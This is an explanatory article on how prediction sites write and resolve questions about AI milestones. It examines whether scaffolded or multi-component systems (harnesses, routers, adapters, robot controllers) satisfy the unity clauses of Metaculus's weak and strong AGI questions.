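# How forecasting questions about AI milestones treat scaffolded and multi-component systems

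## How a forecasting question settles what counts as an AI system

A forecasting question is about a future event, such as whether or when an AI system will win a gold medal at a mathematics competition. Many people assign probabilities to the possible answers, and websites collect and combine these forecasts, then score or pay the participants according to what happened. Each question has resolution criteria, which specify what must happen for the question to settle, and how it settles. These criteria can be short for an election, but they are harder to write for an AI milestone because the "AI" that reaches it is often a trained model together with software that engineers have built around it, sometimes with several models working at once. Someone has to decide whether an achievement by the whole combination counts, and who decides varies by website.

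### Who writes the text and who applies it

Metaculus is a forecasting site founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Participants state a probability or, for a date question, spread their probability over a range of dates. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. For a date question, the community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. Forecasters do not bet, but they gain and lose points. In the site's example, someone who stayed at 80% for all five days of a question that resolved Yes gained 70 points on one of the two scores, and someone who stayed at 20% for four of those days lost 68.

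Any registered user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators select and edit the proposals. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells question writers to leave little room for discretion, think through edge cases, and try the political scientist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test". A question passes if a person who sees the future could say definitively whether its criteria came true. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on the test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply.

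Only Metaculus administrators can resolve questions, and question authors may not reserve that power for themselves. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous is for cases where nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled is for cases where the facts are clear but the question's text does not fit them. Forecasters receive no score for either. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract and gives them precedence over the background section. Administrators can clarify an open question, but they consider the harm to people who have already forecast on it. They therefore do this mostly when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much. For a few exceptionally important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to choose the resolution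 that fits best.

Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money called mana, works in almost the opposite way. A share in the correct outcome pays 1 mana, so traders read a price of 0.75 as a 75% chance. Anyone can open a market, and its creator resolves it using their own judgment. In *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are vague or that events have made outdated, and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Some creators also publish standing rules. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns traders that he will overrule a data source he finds egregiously wrong, and that his judgment is final on subjective questions.

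Moderators can overturn a creator's resolution, though rarely. Manifold's instructions allow them to correct a resolution that everyone agrees contradicts the criteria, but they must leave in place one that can be defended, "even if poorly". If the creator is inactive and the criteria can be read in more than one way, three moderators must all agree on one reading. Otherwise, they cancel the market.

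On the real-money exchanges, a winning contract pays one dollar and a losing one pays nothing. Kalshi, a US exchange, files its contract terms with the federal derivatives regulator. It explains in *Market Outcomes* that it determines each result itself, using the contract's rules and a source named in the contract. Traders can ask for a settlement, but they don't make the decision. According to Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, an internal markets team decides, a board committee sits above that team, and no independent body hears appeals. If Kalshi judges an outcome unresolvable, it can settle at the last traded price.

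According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, anyone may propose an outcome for a question by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. A dispute opens a second round, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Staff can publish "additional context" during trading, as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. *Mantic Monday*, an early 2026 column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that in practice voters almost always follow Polymarket's stated opinion, because those on the losing side forfeit tokens and each voter is trying to guess how the rest will vote. On Polymarket's separate US version, staff resolve markets directly, according to Shepstone.

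These arrangements can produce different answers from the same facts. In February 2026, both exchanges ran markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She came on stage, danced, and appeared to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi's rules did not count dancing in the background as a performance. The exchange declared the outcome unclear and paid Yes holders 26 cents. Polymarket, whose rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, paid Yes holders the full dollar.

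### A model and its scaffolding

Whether a dancer performed is at least a question about one person. With AI it is often unclear who or what the performer is.

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it can't take actions such as pressing buttons, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what someone feeds back to it. To make it carry out longer tasks, people build software around it that includes prompts, memory, tools, and calls to other copies of the model. This software is called scaffolding, and the scaffolding that runs a model in a particular test or game is called its harness.

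Suppose a team wants a language model to finish a long adventure game. Each turn, a small program sends the model a screenshot, a standing prompt that explains the task, and a file of notes the model wrote on earlier turns. The model replies with a button to press or a destination, such as the door at the top right of the room. For a destination, a route-finding program computes a path across the map and presses the direction keys. If the screen shows a puzzle with sliding blocks, the model sends a description of it to a second copy of itself, which has a separate prompt about puzzles and returns a list of moves.

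| Part of the set-up | What it does | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Main copy of the language model | Reads screenshot and notes, picks the next action | Model |
| Second copy | Solves block puzzles on request | Model (same training, different prompt) |
| Screenshot and button software | Carries images in and key presses out | Ordinary program |
| Notes file | Stores what the model wrote earlier | Ordinary storage; the model writes the contents |
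| Route-finder | Computes a path to a chosen spot | Ordinary program |
| Wording of the prompts | Tells each copy what to attend to | Human decision |
| Supplying a route-finder and a puzzle copy | Takes two difficulties off the main model | Human decision |

The whole setup is a multi-component system, one made of several models or programs that each have their own job. How many AI systems it contains depends on how one counts. It has only one trained model, but two copies of that model run with separate instructions, and a program with no learning in it does much of the walking.

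Small details of the harness also change how much of the achievement belongs to the model. If the model has to draw the route-finder's map from what it has seen on screen, it still does much of the exploring itself, but if the engineers read the map out of the game's memory, the model has information that a human player would lack. If the model wrote the route-finder itself during play, the tool is the model's own work rather than human help.

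### Five decisions in the text

Anyone who writes resolution criteria for this kind of milestone has five decisions to make. If the writer leaves one out, whoever resolves the question has to make it.

A forecasting question can settle whether a single system must do everything. Wording that requires this is a unity clause, and the Metaculus question on weakly general AI has one. The clause matters most when the criteria list several unrelated tests, because without it a developer could bundle four specialist programs, each able to pass one test, and claim the milestone. It is hard to define what makes the parts one system. If they must share training, the two copies in the adventure game would qualify, but it is unclear whether the route-finder would. If they only need to share an interface, practically any combination would qualify.

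A question writer who cares which tools a system may use has to name them, because a general phrase such as "an AI" leaves this open. A calculator is irrelevant to a test of essay writing but close to cheating in a test of arithmetic, and web search may invalidate a test if the answers are online.

Human engineering for the specific task is harder to define. It ranges from a prompt that only lists the buttons to one with a full walkthrough of the game, which the model just has to follow. Most harnesses lie somewhere in between, and there is no natural unit for setting a limit. A question writer can avoid this problem by requiring that the same harness also work on other games, or by forbidding hints about this one, though someone must then judge what counts as a hint.

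A mid-run change is an alteration that people make to the harness while the system is still attempting the task, which may take weeks. Suppose a model playing a game has been circling in a cave for three days, and an engineer watching it adds a line to the prompt about checking its notes before turning back. The model then gets out. Nobody touched the controls, but the engineer diagnosed the failure, and recovering from one's own failures is a large part of what makes a long game hard. Some mid-run changes are harmless. Repairing a crashed screenshot program, for example, doesn't help the model find its way out of the cave. If the criteria only ban human intervention, readers may disagree about whether the ban covers both kinds of change or neither. The Manifold market on a language model finishing Pokémon needed rulings on scaffolding.

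What remains is how many attempts the system gets, and how much time and money. Best-of-k means letting a system produce *k* answers and counting the best one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

so a system that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Much depends on who picks the winner. If the graders look through all ten answers and credit the correct one, the system has had ten chances. If the system compares its own ten drafts without seeing the answer key and submits one, it has made a single attempt, an expensive one, much as a student does who fills several sheets of scrap paper. Criteria that say only that the AI must "solve the problem" fit both. They also fit a run that costs a thousand times what a human expert would charge, which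 matters if the forecast is supposed to say something about when AI becomes useful.

### The letter of a criterion and its author's purpose

An event can satisfy the wording of a question without satisfying what its author wanted to know, or the reverse. This happens often in prediction markets on ordinary news. *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on the television audience of the 2025 Oscars, which was to resolve once a major news source published a figure. The *New York Times* published one within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure, so everyone who had bet on the true audience size lost, although the market was presumably meant to predict that size. Shepstone lists the episode among Kalshi's errors, while *Mantic Monday* treats it as an honest case of ambiguous rules. The latter view seems fairer, since a major news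 source had published a figure, as the rules required. *Mantic Monday* also argues that exchanges already obsess over such wording and that no text can specify every possible state of the world.

The adventure game question can also be read in two ways. If the criteria say that an AI must finish the game, the harness described above literally meets them. An author who chose the game to test navigation and planning will be dissatisfied, because the route-finder did much of the navigating. But the author's purpose doesn't always favour the stricter reading. Human players keep notes and look at maps too. An author who wanted to know when machines will be able to do long tasks by any means should accept the harness, since people who use AI for work will also build one. The author's purpose isn't clear from the criteria alone. On Manifold, traders can ask the question's creator, if the creator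 is still active. Metaculus administrators rely on what they call a reasonable interpretation of the written text, and may have to annul the question if two such interpretations conflict.

These problems are worse in older questions. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the longer a question runs, the more time the world has to change until the text no longer makes sense. This problem has been acute for AI questions. Before there were language-model agents, meaning models that act over many steps using tools, a question's author would naturally picture one trained program taking one test. The author might well think to rule out a bundle of specialist programs, which was a familiar trick, but would hardly have thought of a notes file, a second copy of the same model or a prompt rewritten halfway through, so the question's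 text doesn't address them.

These questions are the hardest to fix. A clarification does little harm in the first week, when few people have forecast and all of them can adjust. After several years, some forecasters have been assuming that tools count and others that they don't, and both groups' scores depend on the answer. Any clarification then changes the question for one of the groups, and if the administrators annul the question, nobody's forecasts receive a score.

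## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

Metaculus question 3479 asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will become publicly known. Anthony (2020) posted it on 18 January 2020 under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from an account that appears to belong to Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre. By the end of October 2025, about 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the community median was October 2027. The question can stay open until 2200.

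The resolution criteria define a weakly general system as "a single unified software system" that can do four tasks, all of which the author considered easy for a typical college-educated person. The tasks have little in common, so the requirement that a single unified system do all four matters a great deal.

### The four tasks

An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, already contains all four. The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test contest, and its silver medal was for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation. No program won the silver medal before the contest ended, around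 the time the question opened. Whoever resolves the question therefore has no official test to consult and must decide how long the conversations should last, who should judge them, and how often a system must succeed to pass "reliably".

The system must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The author gave Winogrande, a much larger collection of such sentences, as an acceptable version. Its makers filtered out many sentences that a program could solve from word associations alone.

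The system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, using only images of the exam pages. In 2016, the 75th percentile was a score of 600. The early text also required the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although developers could use any other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct.

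The remaining task is to learn the Atari version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 platform game in which the player guides an explorer through an Aztec pyramid full of traps. The system must explore all 24 rooms using "just visual inputs and standard controls", with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. AI researchers had long used this game to test exploration, because a player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring a single point. A program that learns by trying random moves almost never gets that far. Metaculus had already asked *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017), where the last estimate from 90 forecasters was June 2019.

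In 2020, the hard part was the limit of 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. That year, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a human baseline on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, but it needed tens of billions of frames. To meet the limit, a system had to learn about as quickly as a patient person.

### Edits to the text

The early title referred to the first "Artificial General Intelligence system", and the text defined AGI by the same four tasks. The author admitted that AGI is difficult to define, and that his definition set a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about matching humans in an adversarial test. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a copy from March 2023 that keeps the question's original date, has the more modest title and lacks that admission. The tasks and the explanation of "unified"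 are word for word the same.

The new title did not change the conditions for resolving the question, but it changed what the forecast seems to be about. Anyone who quoted the early forecast as a date for AGI was quoting a date for success on two language tests, a mathematics exam and an Atari game. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly complained that forecasts on the renamed question are about its specific resolution criteria, not weak AGI.

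In March 2023, the question still required that a model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. That limit has since been removed, which changed the task. Practice exams are all over the internet and the large AI developers don't publish their training data, so a company that trains a model on much of the web can hardly show that it met the limit. Under the original wording, a model could answer every question correctly and the adjudicator could still be unable to say that it had passed. Now a high score is enough, even if the model has seen dozens of similar exams. The change was unfair to anyone who had forecast a late date because of the limit, but the limit was never going to work well because nobody outside the company could check it.

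Both copies accept either a direct demonstration of the system or a "confident credible statement" by its developers that an existing system can satisfy the criteria. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses "in good faith", decide by majority vote.

This arrangement doesn't fit well with Metaculus's general guidelines, which leave resolution to administrators. Perhaps the three would rule on the system and an administrator would then enter the result, but neither document describes such a procedure. It is also unclear how much disagreement would trigger a vote. The question had 565 comments by October 2025, so some disagreement about any candidate seems certain.

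### Which designs count as unified

The author wrote that a "unified" system should be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT or Winograd question, or report its progress and identify objects while playing the game. He wanted the system to "not simply be cobbled together" from sub-systems specialised to such tasks, and didn't really mean to add a test of introspection.

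An adjudicator could therefore check what the system can report about its own work or how its makers built it. For most designs, both checks will give the same result. Where they differ, the remark about introspection suggests that the adjudicator should go by how the system was built.

One possible design is a single network that developers fine-tune on every task by training it further on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and recordings of the game. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that such a system would satisfy the clause. If someone fine-tuned GPT-5 this way, the same network would handle all the tasks, with no separate component for Montezuma's Revenge. It could also explain its SAT reasoning and describe the objects on the screen. The commenter argued that a developer could therefore reach the milestone without building a more general system, since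 fine-tuning on one task probably makes a network worse at dissimilar ones.

The other person in the exchange accepted this but replied that nobody seemed to be doing it, even though it looked feasible. The critic also objected that if some forecasters read the clause differently, the combined forecast mixes answers to different questions and is useless as evidence.

The critic is right about the wording, because one fine-tuned network isn't a set of sub-systems. The argument is weaker on the author's purpose, because he also wanted a system "applicable to many problems", which would be a strange description of a network that had lost most of its other abilities. The practical reply also matters, since the question is about dates. A large developer gains little by tuning its best model for an old Atari game, but a hobbyist might tune an openly available model for fun, and the criteria don't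 require the system to come from a large company.

Developers often take a shortcut that makes this design harder to classify. They leave the shared network unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task. A network with four adapters, which the software swaps in as needed, is still mostly one model, but the adapters are separable, specialised parts, and the critic's argument depended on the system having no such parts.

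The clause is meant to exclude a router that passes each task to a specialist program. The case is easy if the specialists are an exam solver and an Atari player connected only by a menu. It is harder if the router is a capable language model that tracks the screen while the Atari program plays, identifies the skull and the key, and reports how many rooms are left. The router could then do everything in the question's examples without playing the game itself. Such a system should still fail, even if one part can describe another's work well, because its makers assembled it from specialists.

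A router is less of a problem when it chooses between general models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025, a router chose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer, and neither was specialised to tasks like those in the question. An adjudicator could reasonably accept the product as one system, or avoid the issue by having the slower model do all four tasks.

A model that writes and calls its own tools is easier to accept. For example, it might write a short program during play to find its way back through rooms it has seen. The program is specialised to that task, but it should count as part of the model's own work because the model wrote it, decides when to run it and can explain how it works.

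It is less obvious whether the system should qualify if the model writes code for a second neural network, lets it practise, and then has it play the game. The second network is a specialised sub-system that can neither read nor answer questions. On the other hand, building a successful player without help is arguably better evidence of generality than playing well. The clause doesn't specify who must have cobbled the sub-systems together, so an adjudicator could accept or reject the system. This case is unlikely to come up, because the second network's practice would presumably count towards the 100-hour limit on play.

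A language model in a human-built game harness can answer exam questions from page images alone, but it needs the harness to play. Whether a single system does both depends on whether "software system" means the model or everything that is running. Under the second, stricter reading, the system that plays the game is different from the one that took the exam. That reading can't be right, since any program needs some connection to the game, and the criteria mention visual inputs and controls.

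It makes more sense to treat the connection as test equipment and ask what else the harness does. A route-finder that engineers wrote for this game is a specialised sub-system, so the clause should exclude it. A page of advice about the game's traps may help the model more than the route-finder does, but it is harder to exclude because text in a prompt is hardly a sub-system.

Another Metaculus question, *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), used wording that might cover such advice. It was about the same game and counted only models without added "domain knowledge". The community median was about 1.08 million points, but the question resolved at 43,791, the bottom of its range. Forecasters may have underestimated how much the restriction excluded, or they may have expected faster progress. Question 3479 has no such restriction. Even if it did, an adjudicator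 would have to decide how to apply it to a language model that may have been trained on walkthroughs of the game.

### Three tasks and three models

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, posted on X that he considered three of the question's four tasks done and only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Task | Model that the tally credits | What the criterion requires |
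|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | A reliable pass, at the standard of the Loebner silver medal |
| Winograd sentences | GPT-3 | 90% on a robust version |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | 75th percentile, from page images only |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |

The tally doesn't satisfy the unity clause, because it credits each task to a different model. GPT-3, for example, accepted only text, so it couldn't have read an image of an exam page or seen a game's screen. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) drew the same distinction in assessing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had also announced a proposed proof of a famous mathematical problem, but a more capable internal model had produced it. The Society warned that abilities demonstrated across several systems are not necessarily Astra's.

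The individual credits have problems too. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, well short of the required 90%. Blockchain.News also gives the SAT requirement as 75%, but the criterion is the 75th percentile.

A current model could very likely match older models' results on the Winograd sentences and the SAT, and so pass both tests if someone ran them. This is less certain for the Turing test, since a more capable model isn't necessarily better at passing for a person. When researchers at the University of California San Diego tested GPT-4.5 in 2025, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time if its prompt told it to adopt a particular persona, and 36% of the time without that instruction. A few lines that people had written into the prompt determined whether it passed. The AGI Society lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for Astra on Turing's test, so it relied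 on older models for that entry.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, long before Mollick's tally, chiefly because of GPT-3 and Agent57. But these were again two separate systems, one for writing and one for playing games. If the spirit of the question is generality in one system, neither had it. The post acknowledges that the requirement for a unified system and the 100-hour limit kept the question open. It also reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works a computer by looking at the screen, had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, which would be a serious handicap in a platform game.

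### GPT-6 Astra plays Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, the one task that Mollick had left open. The gameplay and the harness (the software around the model) both affect whether a run like this meets the criterion, but footage of a game screen can't show who wrote the harness or what information the model received.

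Another Astra run from the same month shows how much a harness can contribute. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the model play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The game stayed paused while Astra received screenshots and information about the player's position and decided what to do. Astra then sent a sequence of inputs, and the software unpaused the game and carried them out. The run took 3,336 tool calls and about 24 hours, but the video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut. CozyBlaze published the code and said that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

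A *Montezuma's Revenge* run with the same kind of harness would fail the criterion, which allows only visual inputs. The system should have to work out the player's position from the picture. Being given that position would be a valuable advantage in a game where a badly timed jump kills the character.

The Atari's controls are a joystick and one button. A model that returns a list of joystick movements, with a duration for each, is using those controls. If the model instead returns "fetch the key" and a program works out the jumps, the program is playing most of the game, and the run shouldn't count.

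Whether the system may pause to think is harder to judge. The Atari 2600 had no pause button, and much of the game's difficulty for people comes from timing. But the criterion refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which makes sense only if the system may run the game at some other speed. Researchers in 2020 also trained their programs on emulators that waited for the next move before advancing, so pausing is acceptable by the practice of that time.

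If pauses are acceptable, it is natural to count the hours by time in the game. A run with the same proportion of pauses as the *Portal* one could then take 1,200 hours by the clock and still be within the limit. Failed attempts should count as well, since the system may learn from them. The text doesn't cover what the engineer learns. If someone spends weeks watching the model fail and rewriting its prompt, the final run benefits from all that play, even if the model retains none of it. This may not matter much with a limit of 100 hours, but it would matter a great deal for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows less than 30 minutes.

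A player can finish levels without visiting all 24 rooms. TASVideos is a site for game runs that people plan frame by frame in an emulator. According to its page *Montezuma's Revenge*, the aim in each pyramid of the Commodore 64 version is to reach a treasure room at the bottom. The Atari version has the same aim, and a player who heads straight for the treasure can leave side rooms unvisited. One run on TASVideos completes all 11 stages of another version while skipping almost every room, but it depends on a glitch that requires pressing up and down at once, which a normal joystick doesn't allow.

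A system could clear several levels and still fail if it missed a room, while one that kept dying might pass if it eventually saw every room. The criteria don't specify whether the exploration has to happen in a single game. Anyone with a full recording can check whether the system saw every room by counting them.

Even a run that met all these conditions would complete only one of the four tasks. Someone would still have to show that Astra can do the other three, of which the Turing test is the least certain. OpenAI could instead state confidently that Astra satisfies the criteria, since the question allows a credible statement from a system's developers in place of a demonstration.

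The question was still open on Metaculus in late July 2026, before Astra's release. Since then, Metaculus does not appear to have ruled on Krug's run, clarified the text or resolved the question. A late ruling wouldn't necessarily mean a late resolution date, because the question resolves to the first day someone publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities. If the question's author and his two experts accepted Astra in 2027 based on a run from September 2026, they would still have to choose between the day OpenAI announced the model and the day someone first showed it exploring all 24 rooms.

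## The Metaculus question on general AI and the adversarial Turing test

Metaculus question 5121 asks when the first "general AI system" will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from March 2026, shows about 1,800 forecasters and 650 comments. As in the question on weakly general AI, a single unified system must pass four tests, and the explanation of "unified" is the same apart from its examples. The tests are much harder. They only have to be possible for "at least some humans", and one requires a robot.

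### The four tests

The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The full criteria appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money mirror of the question. "Adversarial" means that judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to unmask the computer. Participants can send text, images and audio files. For example, a judge could send a photo of a crowded kitchen and ask what the cook has forgotten, or ask for a voice message in reply. One successful test is enough if Metaculus administrators consider it well designed, even though the criteria say the system must pass "reliably".

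A language model might produce the voice message with a separate speech program, and the criteria don't cover this. A judge who listens for odd intonation would then be testing the speech program, even though it only reads out the model's words.

For the robotics test, the system has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the 1979 Ferrari 312 T4 Formula One car, or something equivalent. Once equipped with "appropriate actuators", such as arms and grippers, it must work autonomously from human-readable instructions. One satisfactory demonstration is enough. There is no limit on time or on the number of parts the robot may break.

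*JARVIS* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm builds LEGO from picture manuals, suggests that current models are a long way from this. Nine AI models attempted 50 tasks, each starting from a partly built structure. With the better of two sets of ready-made robot skills, they averaged 14.71 out of 100, and their scores fell sharply as the number of bricks to place rose. Even the hard tasks needed only about ten bricks on average. Part of the scoring was also lenient, counting a brick as placed if it ended up within 5 centimetres of its target. A detailed car kit would be harder to build because it has more parts in more shapes, and a real arm can drop them.

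The knowledge test is MMLU, a multiple-choice dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Its 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to law. Manifold's mirror of the question requires a mean of at least 90%, and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki lists only the 90% mean, so Metaculus had dropped the 75% floor by March 2026. The mirror is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as the original, but a month later it still had the old wording, so anyone who traded on it without checking Metaculus was forecasting a stricter test than the one that applied.

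Without the 75% floor for each subject, a system that scored 92% in 56 subjects could score zero in the remaining one and still average 90%. But the floor made the result depend on the quality of each subject's questions. When researchers rechecked MMLU in 2024, they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so a system with perfect knowledge of virology might have scored below 75%. Metaculus may have removed the floor for this reason.

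The programming test comes from APPS, a collection of coding problems that Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues published in 2021. The system must reach at least 90% "top-1 strict accuracy" on the interview-level problems. "Strict" means a program earns credit only if it passes every test case. "Top-1" means only the first answer counts, whereas top-k accuracy is based on the best of *k* answers.

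The first-answer rule excludes systems that would pass only by submitting many answers to each problem. If attempts are independent, a system that solves any given problem only 21% of the time would have an expected score of just over 90% with ten answers per problem, which is enough to pass. This was a concern in 2021, when OpenAI reported that its coding model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), a question about coding problems, likewise counts only the system's first answer.

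A coding agent that rewrites its program five times before submitting it should count as giving a first answer, as long as it never sees the hidden test cases. The wording leaves a little doubt, because it describes top-k accuracy in terms of "outputs from the model", and each draft is an output. Web search is a more serious problem, because people post solutions to practice problems online and the text doesn't forbid looking them up.

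### A robot with two models

Many robots now run on two models. One reasons about the task in words, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines a vision-language-action model with a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which supplies the "high-level intelligence". According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the ER models have since come to coordinate motor models.

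Suppose a robot like this builds the Ferrari. The language model processes the manual and a camera image of the parts on the table, then sends the motor controller an instruction to pick up the left front wheel. The controller, which its developers trained separately on recordings of robot movements, moves the arm. The language model then checks the camera image and sends either the next instruction or an instruction to try again.

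There is a good argument that this is one system. The language model makes every decision about the assembly, and it can report its progress and name the parts, as the unity clause requires. The controller couldn't build the car alone, because it can't select the next step. The clause excludes only sub-systems specialised to tasks like the four tests, so it doesn't exclude a controller that can handle many kinds of objects. The criteria also let someone equip the system with actuators, which need software to turn commands into motion, and people don't usually count that software as a second AI.

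The argument that the robot is two systems starts from the purpose of the test, which is to check whether a system can do a physical task as well as explain it. Language models could explain how to fit a wheel to an axle years ago, but they couldn't do it. In this robot, the dexterity comes from the controller, which was trained separately and can't hold a conversation or write a program. The robot's developers could replace it with another company's controller without changing the language model. If the robot then became clumsy, it would be hard to maintain that the skill had ever been the language model's. The phrase about actuators gives little support to the one-system view, because an actuator is hardware and the criteria require a single *software* system.

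In the comparable Atari case, a language model that hands *Montezuma's Revenge* to a specialist program should fail, because the specialist plays the entire game. The robot's controller, by contrast, carries out only short steps that the language model chooses. An adjudicator could reasonably accept the pair if the controller follows a wide range of short instructions, and reject it if the developers trained the controller to assemble the Ferrari kit from start to finish. A controller trained mostly on small wheels and screws would fall in between.

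Engineers can also write the motor skills by hand. In *JARVIS*, the language model writes a Python program that calls skills from a library, and ordinary motion-planning software moves the arm. The nine models averaged 7.88 with a generic library and 14.71 with a library of skills for the assembly task, so nearly half of the higher score came from engineering for this kind of task. The generic library is ordinary robot software, but the unity clause should exclude a skill written for placing bricks because it resembles a route-finder written for one game.

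Most of the difficulty disappears if the language model controls the arm itself. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this without task-specific training, by looking at camera images, issuing gripper commands, and adjusting them according to what happens. Its average success rate across 42 simulated tasks was 22.48%, slightly ahead of the 19.34% of DM0.5, a model trained for robot control. Conventional software still has to turn gripper commands into joint movements, but no second model has learned the skill. This is as close to one system as a robot is likely to get. Its reported delays and cost wouldn't matter for the Ferrari under the criteria as written.

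### Three routes to a resolution

Question 5121 resolves when the first of three things happens: someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, the developers of an existing system make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The committee could therefore declare the milestone reached even if nobody had run the tests, whereas on the question about weakly general AI such a committee only settles disputes.

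An assembled system would qualify most easily through a statement from its developers. A company could truthfully state that its product passes all four tests, even if the product routes each test to a different model behind a single interface. The statement should also cover unity, which is one of the criteria. But what a company sells as one product may not be what the question's author meant by one system, and outsiders usually can't see how the parts fit together. Someone at Metaculus would have to find the statement credible, but could do so without testing the system. The company wouldn't need to hold a Turing test, so the administrators would have no test design to judge.

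The committee could do better by asking the developers how they built the system, but it does not have to ask and they do not have to answer. It could instead have the system explain its answers and describe the assembly as it works. This is a weak check, because a language model can give a good account of work that another program did.

A direct demonstration is the strictest route, but it isn't a reliable test of unity either. One Turing test and one assembled car are enough, and a developer could hold them months apart using different versions of a model that share a name. A proper test of unity would have the same version take all four tests while observers checked which programs ran during each, but the criteria don't require this.

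Some question writers trust developers less. The creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* refuses to "just believe Sam Altman [the head of OpenAI] or whoever" and plans to err on the side of disbelief. The creator calls question 5121's criteria a good start but wants stronger ones. The market drops the robotics test, however, because the market covers only mental abilities.

Even a genuine pass might not amount to general intelligence. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve Yes if its creator finds it absurd to call the system that settles question 5121 an AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. The creator's rough standard is that an AGI should have no fundamental limitation that prevents it from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines. In April 2026 the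 market stood at 76%, but its seven traders were too few to show how widespread the doubt is, and they were partly betting on how one person will feel years from now.

### Questions with only a Turing test

A question that sets only one test has less need for a unity clause, because there are no separate tasks to divide among specialists. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes about AI timelines, wrote Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which had 175 forecasters by October 2025. In his original wording, a "long" test lasts at least two hours, and an "informed" one has judges and human participants who are experts on AI and know how it tends to fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which would be one participant out of five.

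A wager made in 2002 sets a higher threshold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with the Long Now Foundation administering the wager. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince two of the judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must be at least as high as those of two of the three humans. The judges needn't be experts on AI.

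Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to both sets of rules and doesn't choose between them. It resolves to the year when an AI system "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test exists, though according to a note the criteria are "still in draft form". If half of the judges considered an AI more human than one weak participant, it would pass under Barnett's rules but fail under the wager's.

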